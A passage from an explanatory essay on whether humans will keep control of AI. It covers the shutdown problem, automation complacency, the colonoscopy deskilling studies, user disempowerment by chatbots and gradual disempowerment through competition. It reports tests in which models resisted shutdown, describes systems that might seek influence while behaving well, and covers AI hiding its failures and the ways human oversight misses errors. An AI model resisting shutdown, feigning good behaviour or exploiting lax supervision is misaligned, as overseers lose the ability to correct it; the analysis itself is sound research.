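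Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution. They added that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Researchers have since made progress on the mathematics. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert any goal into one that meets four of the requirements, with an extension for agents that the system creates. But training doesn't reliably give a modern AI system the goal its developers chose, so it may not instill a converted goal either.

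Training might work better than the mathematics suggests. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a roughly corrigible system, one that mostly accepts correction and shutdown, may help its developers make it more corrigible. This could happen if training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. No one has yet shown whether training tends to have this effect or to produce systems that protect their goals.

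### Would a machine ignore an urgent warning?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks writers on AI catastrophe have overstated these difficulties. The theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop, and a request can change what it does. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can also inform the machine. If people urgently warn it that it is about to cause a disaster, it should raise its estimate of the chance of disaster, and if it cares about the outcome, it will want to stop. To carry on, it would have to be badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it.

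According to Thorstad's review, some leading models have resisted being shut down in tests, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

His argument is a good reason not to treat resistance as the default. But like the off-switch game, it requires the machine to care about people and treat their warnings as evidence. It is also about preventing catastrophe, when those warnings would be most emphatic. People also need the switch for lesser harms, such as an agent quietly wasting a firm's money. Their warnings would then be less emphatic, and a confident machine would have more reason to think they were mistaken.

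Thorstad also objects that making machines easy to stop can make them less useful. He points to a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In a simple grid game, the agents collected as many coins as possible in whatever length of game they got, but they chose at random between short and long games, even when a longer one offered far more coins. Other methods might reduce performance less. Still, a developer may hesitate to train an agent to have so little preference for finishing its work.

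Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, develops the stranger idea of making shutdown the AI's main goal and its useful work only a fallback. Designers would put the AI inside a barrier that any dangerously capable AI could cross, with an off switch on the other side. An AI too weak to get out would do its work, while a dangerously strong one would get out and switch itself off. Conitzer warns that the AI might do damage on the way to the switch, and that its owners might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the barrier and starting it again.

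### Who can do without whom?

Conitzer points out that any plan that relies on people to order a shutdown can fail because they may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits. A Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026 gives some idea of what they would be giving up. Server problems disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot for more than 12 hours. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, and pharmacists warned of delays to prescriptions, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the failure reached 74 countries and territories.

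CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) gives estimates by the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy. The outage affected about 420 million people and cost employers and users roughly $7 billion, or about $17 per person. The 2003 blackout, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity, caused nearly $10.7 billion in direct losses in today's money.

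A society can bear a loss of $7 billion. If switching off a system cost that much and leaving it on risked a $1 trillion disaster, switching it off would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was above 0.7%. But in an emergency, nobody could show that the chance was 1% and not 0.1%. The $7 billion loss would be certain, and the person who gave the order would get the blame. A planned shutdown could cost less than $7 billion because people could prepare for it, or more because a dangerous system might have to stay off for months.

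Serious consequences can deter people from switching off a system that doesn't resist. In *Here's How We Can Stop Rogue A.I. From Imitating HAL 9000* (Brown, 2016), Armstrong says nobody designed Google's search algorithm to be impossible to turn off, but it has "co-evolved to be that way" because switching it off would have such heavy financial and legal consequences.

Machines also depend on people for electricity, cooling, buildings, new chips and repairs. In May 2026 lightning caused voltage fluctuations that disrupted cooling at Microsoft data centres in the western United States, and rising temperatures forced equipment to shut down, causing a 22-hour outage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the November failure affected AI companies as well as schools and police departments. An AI system that took control tomorrow would still need thousands of people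 to work at power stations and chip factories.

This gives people a second way to switch the machines off, by refusing to supply them. It also gives a machine with long-term aims a reason to keep people alive and working, much as Butler expected, but not a reason to obey them. Refusal would take many people acting together, and some of them would be cutting off the systems that run their own hospitals and banks.

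For now people are in the better position, because they managed without AI until recently, while machines have always needed people. But that could change. Robots may take over more of the repairs, and people may close the offices, retire the software and forget the skills they would need to work without AI. The Polar Inuit could not rebuild their kayaks from memory, and a company that has let AI agents do its accounts for ten years may find it hard to take them back.

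Conitzer describes an extreme case in which a powerful AI wants to be shut down but for years can't manage it. Meanwhile, it works so well that people come to depend on it for their survival. Then it finds a way to switch itself off. The switch works as its designers intended, but the shutdown is disastrous. To avoid this dependence, people would have to keep another way of doing the work in regular use, and pay for it even when they don't need it.

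## How well do people supervise machines that are usually right?

An off switch is useful only if somebody notices that the machine has gone wrong. The fourth support for the belief in lasting human dominance is that people watch what machines do and will notice mistakes in time to correct them. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision for decades, mostly in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and have found that even skilled people who are trying hard do it badly when a machine seldom fails.

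### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to replace them with machines, but still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. In an industrial plant, this usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some managers make operators keep a log to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

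Taking over is harder still. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual, and has to act without a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

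For Bainbridge, the most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the computer takes more factors into account and decides faster, so nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is a weak basis for judging the results too.

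Nearly 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that rely critically on technology and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but these ironies remained. The improvement may even have made them worse, because the supervisor of a machine that fails less often gets less practice at handling failures and has less reason to watch it.

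### Complacency and bias

Researchers distinguish two ways supervision goes wrong. Automation complacency is when people who are meant to monitor a machine check it less carefully because it is usually right. Automation bias is when people follow a machine's advice even though other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a pharmacist might use software that checks whether prescriptions are safe. A complacent pharmacist stops reading the prescriptions that the software has cleared. A pharmacist with automation bias reads one, sees that the patient is allergic to the drug, and hands it over anyway because the software gave no warning.

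In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. They had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on track by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some people, its reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

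After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. How constant the reliability was seems to have mattered, as well as how high it was. People have no reason to look again at a machine that always performs the same way, but they keep checking one that visibly gets worse from time to time.

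In a second test, people only had to monitor the system, and they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So participants could see the failures, but in the fuller version of the task they were attending to other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research and likewise concluded that complacency occurs when people are doing several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They explained both complacency and bias as problems of attention, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated the two separately.

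These results don't show that companies should give people no task except monitoring. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge's limit, and failures must have been fairly common for the researchers to measure how many of them people caught. A guard who watches a reliable system for eight hours has to pay attention for much longer and sees fewer failures.

People sometimes rely less on a machine when they have more work. Bainbridge quotes an earlier researcher, Sinaiko, who found that people let a computer assign most tasks when the load was light, but overruled it much more often when the load was heavy. Bainbridge concluded that people's behaviour depends heavily on what they believe the computer can do.

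### One error in a thousand cases

Trusting the machine is often reasonable. Suppose an insurer makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a day. People working alone get 200 wrong, and a machine gets 10 wrong. The insurer switches to the machine and asks staff to review every decision.

If each review takes a minute, the reviews take 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people. Each reviewer checks 480 cases a day and comes across a mistake about once every two working days. Skipping a case carries only a one-in-a-thousand risk of letting a mistake through, and it frees a minute for work whose results somebody will notice. Under these conditions, checking can decline even if the reviewers aren't lazy.

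Careful reviewers also have a good reason to distrust their own objections. Suppose they judge every case afresh and still make mistakes in 2% of cases, independently of the machine. On an ordinary day they will disagree with the machine about 210 times. The reviewer will be wrong in about 200 of those cases and the machine in about 10, so a reviewer who disagrees has about a 5% chance of being right. If reviewers overruled the machine every time they disagreed, the insurer would be back to 200 mistakes a day.

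Now suppose that one morning the machine errs on 500 cases, perhaps because somebody changed the format of a form.

| | Ordinary day (machine wrong on 10) | Bad day (machine wrong on 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes if reviewers accept everything | 10 | 500 |
| Mistakes if reviewers overrule the machine whenever they disagree | 200 | 200 |
| Number of disagreements | about 210 | 680 |
| Chance that a disagreeing reviewer is right | about 5% | about 72% |

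The reviewers' habit worked well for the insurer all year, but it is now the wrong one, and nobody has told them. If they still catch one mistake in five, 400 get through, twice as many as people alone would have made. Reviewers who judged each case themselves would notice that their disagreements with the machine had more than tripled, but those who have stopped forming their own opinions would miss the change because they no longer disagree with it.

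Even so, the insurer was right to use the machine. With one bad day a year and reviewers who accept everything, it makes 4,140 mistakes a year, compared with 73,000 for people alone. People would do better on average only if the machine had a bad day more than about 39% of the time. The damage is greater if nobody notices the fault for months, or if the 500 wrong decisions all fall on the same kind of customer. A faulty program repeats its mistake whenever the same situation comes up, while people's mistakes tend to be scattered.

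The example therefore supports relying on the machine, but it undermines the claim that people are supervising it. An insurer could truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, and might satisfy laws that require human oversight, even though the reviews hardly change any outcome.

### Doctors on days without AI

Studies of doctors provide some of the best evidence on how working with a reliable machine affects people's own performance. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

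*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The paper compares 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the whole drop, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients for every 1,000 examined without it.

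The 19 doctors had more than 27 years' experience on average, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

However, much else changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the drop. The workload and the AI might also have acted together, since complacency appears mainly when people are busy. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had initially been highest,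 perhaps partly because chance had raised those initial rates. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, this was the only study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill through using AI. A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

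| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' rate rose by a statistically significant amount while they used AI, but neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The doctors also estimated polyp sizes themselves.

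Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their performance without it. The effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, the Polish doctors were searching for adenomas less carefully, which is closer to complacency than to loss of skill. In an experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help.

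A temporary effect is less worrying than a permanent loss of skill. But hospitals that introduce AI intend to keep using it, so the effect on their doctors would persist. If the AI went down for a day, those doctors would be examining patients with reduced attention.

Bainbridge worried most about later generations. She suspected that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Colonoscopy offers some evidence against this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at six doctors' independent work after training and reported better results for those who had trained with AI. But six doctors is a very small sample, and this kind of AI marks a spot on the screen while the doctor carries out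 the examination. A trainee whose AI did the whole job would get much less practice.

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher detection rates with AI, particularly for very small polyps, though nobody yet knows whether this saves lives. An analysis of 20 trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues put the gain at 8.1 percentage points. In their own data from the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it in the same months, but they had found them in 28.4% before AI was introduced. Part of the gain measured in trials could therefore come from AI having already lowered the detection rate of doctors working without it.

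### When the user is the only supervisor

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner usually lacks the checks that help a doctor catch mistakes, such as colleagues and pathology reports. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

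Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a chatbot that held 10 million conversations a day would have 5,000 severe cases among them.

Some users handed over decisions to the AI almost completely. In one group of conversations, people asked what to say to a romantic partner, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. The AI wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. People used these messages with little or no change. A few people later regretted sending messages drafted by AI, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

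The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The data cover only conversations on which users had chosen to send feedback, so the rise may reflect a change in who sent feedback or how much they trusted AI. It coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues say their data can't show whether the models caused it.

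In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Users' approval is therefore a poor warning sign, because they may be most pleased when they have stopped judging for themselves. Their approval can also affect how models behave, since developers use people's preferences to train them. Sharma and colleagues found that a system used to score replies during training sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They leave open the possibility that many people want to defer.

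Handing a task to a machine isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They consider the loss of a skill disempowering only if people need that skill to understand the world, know what they value or act on those values. By that standard, most calculator users would not be disempowered, but someone who can no longer write an apology without help might be.

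Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a simple model to show how reliance could build up while a person's goals stay the same. His example is someone who asks an AI for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking, and after a year can't work out the route alone. In his model, a person follows the adviser with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round, ε changes:

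new ε = (1 − δ) × old ε + η × (1 − old ε)

Here η is how much the adviser's message increases reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.05, δ is 0.01, and the person starts with no reliance. After ten rounds they follow the advice about 38% of the time, and after fifty about 80%. Reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), or 83%. If the adviser then stops encouraging reliance, reliance takes about 69 rounds to fall by half. So a person can be free to ignore any piece of advice and still follow most of it.

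Oberman then asks what an adviser would do if its reward were the user's approval in each round. Building up the user's reliance benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough to make the effort worthwhile. In one of his examples, the adviser's best strategy is never to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to build it in sessions of 16. Limiting the adviser's memory to a short enough span removes the incentive. Oberman calls his rule for reliance a caricature. It ignores people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, so it fits a user who follows directions turn by turn better than one who learns from them that there is traffic ahead.

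### Approving what agents do

Users of AI agents supervise actions as well as advice. An agent can ask permission before each step, such as editing a file or sending an email, but this keeps the user in charge only if they read the requests. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in a thousand would do harm. The user would see a harmful request about once every five working days. Reading each request for half a minute would take 100 minutes a day, which is much of the time the agent was meant to save. Many people would start clicking "yes" without reading, or let the agent act without asking.

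A user who stops an agent's permission requests may supervise it at least as well as one who keeps them, because carefully examining the finished result can catch mistakes that a person approving 200 separate steps would miss. Checking afterward fails for actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a stranger or deleting the only copy of a file. It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask permission only for such actions, so that requests are rare enough to get the user's attention.

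A person cannot follow every step taken by a team of AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR's investigators needed other AI agents to sort out the attackers' motives. Machines can supervise other machines faster than any person could, but people then need a way to check the supervising machine. Bainbridge found the same problem with alarms.

### The school in Minab

Poor supervision of AI may have contributed to a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, though the case is disputed. The strike took place during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, in which Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the US company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence,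 ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

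The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, who saw the warnings, or how long anybody spent checking. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people could have worked on them at the same time, so the pace alone doesn't prove the checks were hasty.

Officials have given explanations that imply different failures. If people approved the target because they trusted the system over a warning in front of them, that would be automation bias. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer might have approved the target from the same records, with or without AI. A reviewer can correct that kind of mistake only with separate information, such as a recent photograph. Even if Amodei is right that a human decides, and that person is therefore responsible, they may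 not have had the time and information to say no.

### Machines that need less watching

Removing the human supervisor can make a system safer. Waymo's driverless cars don't rely on a person at the wheel to stay alert for hours in case the software fails. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it covers a large number of miles and found a large difference.

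Waymo's cars still make mistakes, and several of them can make the same one. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. People were supervising the fleet's record rather than each car's driving, and they noticed the pattern and acted. That worked because a car on a closed road is easy to see, whereas a wrong decision about an insurance claim or a loan can stay hidden for years.

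The insurer could also supervise the machine's record, if it created one. Instead of glancing at all 10,000 decisions, its staff could pick 100 at random each day and spend half an hour on each, working out the answer before looking at the machine's. This would take 50 hours instead of 167. If their checks were always right and they raised the alarm whenever they found two or more mistakes, they would catch 96% of the days on which the machine got 500 decisions wrong, and raise a false alarm less than twice a year. The method would usually miss a rare mistake with terrible consequences, so cases where an error could kill someone would still need a separate check.

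Bainbridge also suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible, so that they stay able to step in. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator as empirically well established. Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

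Designers can also make failures easier to see. An automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously. She argued that if people must check a computer's individual decisions, it has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. A NASA presentation on automation failures is more optimistic. Its premise is that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, but it proposes that showing operators what the system is doing could reduce the problems without giving up the benefits. But showing people more doesn't help if they have no time to look. In one study Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to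 their work.

Some failures happen too fast for a human supervisor to respond. For a nuclear reactor that could go wrong within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

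## How could control pass to machines without anyone seizing it?

People could supervise every machine well and still lose influence if institutions stopped needing people. Today no government or company can ignore people for long, because people do the work, pay the taxes, buy the goods and serve in the army. The fifth support for the belief in human control is that this dependence will continue.

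The main argument against the belief that human dominance will last concerns gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control without anyone seizing power. Butler had a similar worry about people's growing subservience to machines, but he did not explain which human advantages would disappear, or in what order.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of the argument. It has six steps:

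1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
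4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so when one drifts it can pull the others with it.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

The second step is the least familiar. Kulveit and colleagues think that dependence on people may do more to make governments responsive and companies useful than elections and competition, the explanations most people would give. They think this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

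Their example from the economy is coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, drivers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, keep a long supply chain going. The chain serves customers because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, goes to pay for labour. That share has been remarkably stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and wages pay for much of it, so if wages went, people would lose much of their power as customers.

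A sceptic could use the same figures to argue the opposite, since labour kept its share through electrification and the arrival of computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do something harder. A calculator does the arithmetic while a person decides which sum is worth doing, but AI may come to do both. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If that model is right, rising wages in the early years would be poor evidence that people were safe.

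This answer depends on a forecast that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all work. The best models still misread pictures that most people find easy to interpret, and customers may still want a human nurse or musician even when a machine could do the job. But people's share of the economy could fall a long way before it reached zero.

### Richer, but with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

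Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and people's choices as consumers direct 70 of them. A generation later it produces 1,000 units, and people direct 140. On average they are twice as rich, but their choices now direct 14% of the economy instead of 70%. The other 860 units might go on data centres, power stations and trade between automated companies, and nothing in the usual economic statistics would look wrong.

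The automated companies might also need land and energy, and outbid people for them. If the prices of housing, food and heating rise fivefold while incomes double, people can afford only 40% as much of them as before. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some goods to become very cheap, so people might have almost unlimited entertainment but be unable to pay the rent.

Many people would gladly accept the first outcome, since they would lose nothing they now enjoy and most have little say over the economy anyway. But it would leave them badly placed to prevent the second. People who direct 14% of an economy can't easily stop the rest of it from bidding up the price of land, unless they still control the state.

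### The state and culture

Governments need people too. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that found states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out orders, and they can refuse. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used automated security forces would need neither its citizens' income nor their cooperation. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

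The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on taxes from AI would likewise lose their incentive to look after citizens, and calls for new taxes on AI before that happens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give their citizens extensive public services but little political power, and so are much better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute.

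Norway is a harder case for the theory because it also earns a great deal from oil, yet its government still answers to its voters. It was a democracy long before it found the oil, which suggests that established institutions can outlast some of the dependence that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people to run its courts and serve in its army, so it can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need people at all.

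Culture depends on people to spread ideas and customs, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has limited the damage they can do, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, an idea no longer needs healthy human communities to spread.

Their early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models were trained on the text. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading. The example therefore shows how easily machines can reproduce a pattern, but it gives much less evidence about whether a pattern could survive among machines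 alone.

The last part of the argument is that the economy, the state and culture may fail to correct one another. If people lose their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues say this merely shifts the burden from the economy to the state. They also point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes.

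Many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, though, so influence runs in both directions. The argument shows that trouble in one institution can spread to the others, but not that it must spread faster than people can repair it. Whether it does depends on how fast AI replaces people and how many of them see what is happening.

### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes an earlier form of this outcome and rejects the picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes much more easily than actual crimes, and an investor can look up what a portfolio is worth on paper but not how much control over real resources it gives. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well,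 so it will improve people's ability to pursue measurable goals much faster than their ability to pursue the others.

At first people would notice the gap between what a system was aiming for and what they wanted, and correct it. If an automated police system cut the number of complaints by making it harder to complain, a city could change the measure. As more of society came to run this way, the corrections would become too complicated for people to work out, so they would use more machine learning to make them, again aimed at something measurable. In the end the police would keep people feeling safe partly by hiding their own failures. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

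He also describes a more violent ending. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while that helps them gain it. If society came to depend on them, a war or a natural disaster could set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order, followed by automated selling, wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares, which fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The collapse took minutes, after a switch to automated trading that had taken years. Because the market recovered so quickly, the crash is a precedent for the speed of such a failure but not for its permanence.

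The two accounts imply different remedies. If the problem were badly measured goals, better measures and better-aligned AI systems would prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because each user would have good reasons to replace other people, as when a company automates its accounting without any hostility toward accountants.

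### Why both firms drop human review

Those good reasons come mainly from competition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind firms that allow it, so replacing human managers will come to seem inevitable even though nobody intends to give up authority.

Two firms, A and B, sell the same service, and both pay staff to review what their AI systems decide. Each earns 10 a year. If one firm drops the review, its service becomes cheaper and faster, so it takes customers from its rival and earns 13, while the rival earns 6. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, prices fall, mistakes go uncaught, and each earns 8.

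| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Firm A can't control what B does, so its managers consider both possibilities. If B keeps its review, A earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A earns 8 by dropping and 6 by keeping. A earns more by dropping its review either way, and B's managers reason the same way. Both firms drop the review and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. This can happen without anyone at either firm being careless or preferring machines to people.

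Now suppose a firm that drops its review pays a penalty of 4.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 9 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 9, B earns 6 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

With the penalty, each firm earns more by keeping the review whatever the other does. It earns 10 instead of 9 if the other firm keeps its review, and 6 instead of 4 if the other drops it. Both firms therefore keep the review and earn 10, and neither pays the penalty. They would make the same choice if, instead of a fine, dropping the review lost them 4 in business from customers who insist on human review.

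Any penalty above 3 works, because 3 is the most a firm can gain by dropping its review. At 2.5, one firm would drop its review and the other would keep it. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, a fine of 4 would cost a firm 2 on average, and both firms could be tempted again, so the fine would have to be above 6. The gain from dropping the review would also grow as AI systems improve, so a penalty that works this year may be too small in a few years. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

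The penalty also has to apply to both firms. If only A's country imposes it, A keeps its human review and B drops its own. B then earns 13 and A earns 6, because most customers have gone to B. Christiano predicted that some states might slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

Firms can sometimes restrain each other without any penalty. Suppose each keeps its review for as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. A firm that drops its review first gains 3 this year and loses 2 in every later year. It will keep its review if it gives each year at least 60% of the weight it gives the year before. This works best between two firms that can see what the other is doing. It would be much harder among fifty firms whose review procedures are secret.

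Firms are under pressure to drop human review only where it costs them more than it brings in. A hospital whose reviewers catch expensive mistakes has good reason to keep them. But people often catch few of the mistakes made by a machine that is usually right, and in those cases a firm can save money by removing a check that wasn't working well. Customers may also benefit from lower prices. The example leaves out the harm to society when thousands of firms do this and nobody is left who understands how the decisions are made.

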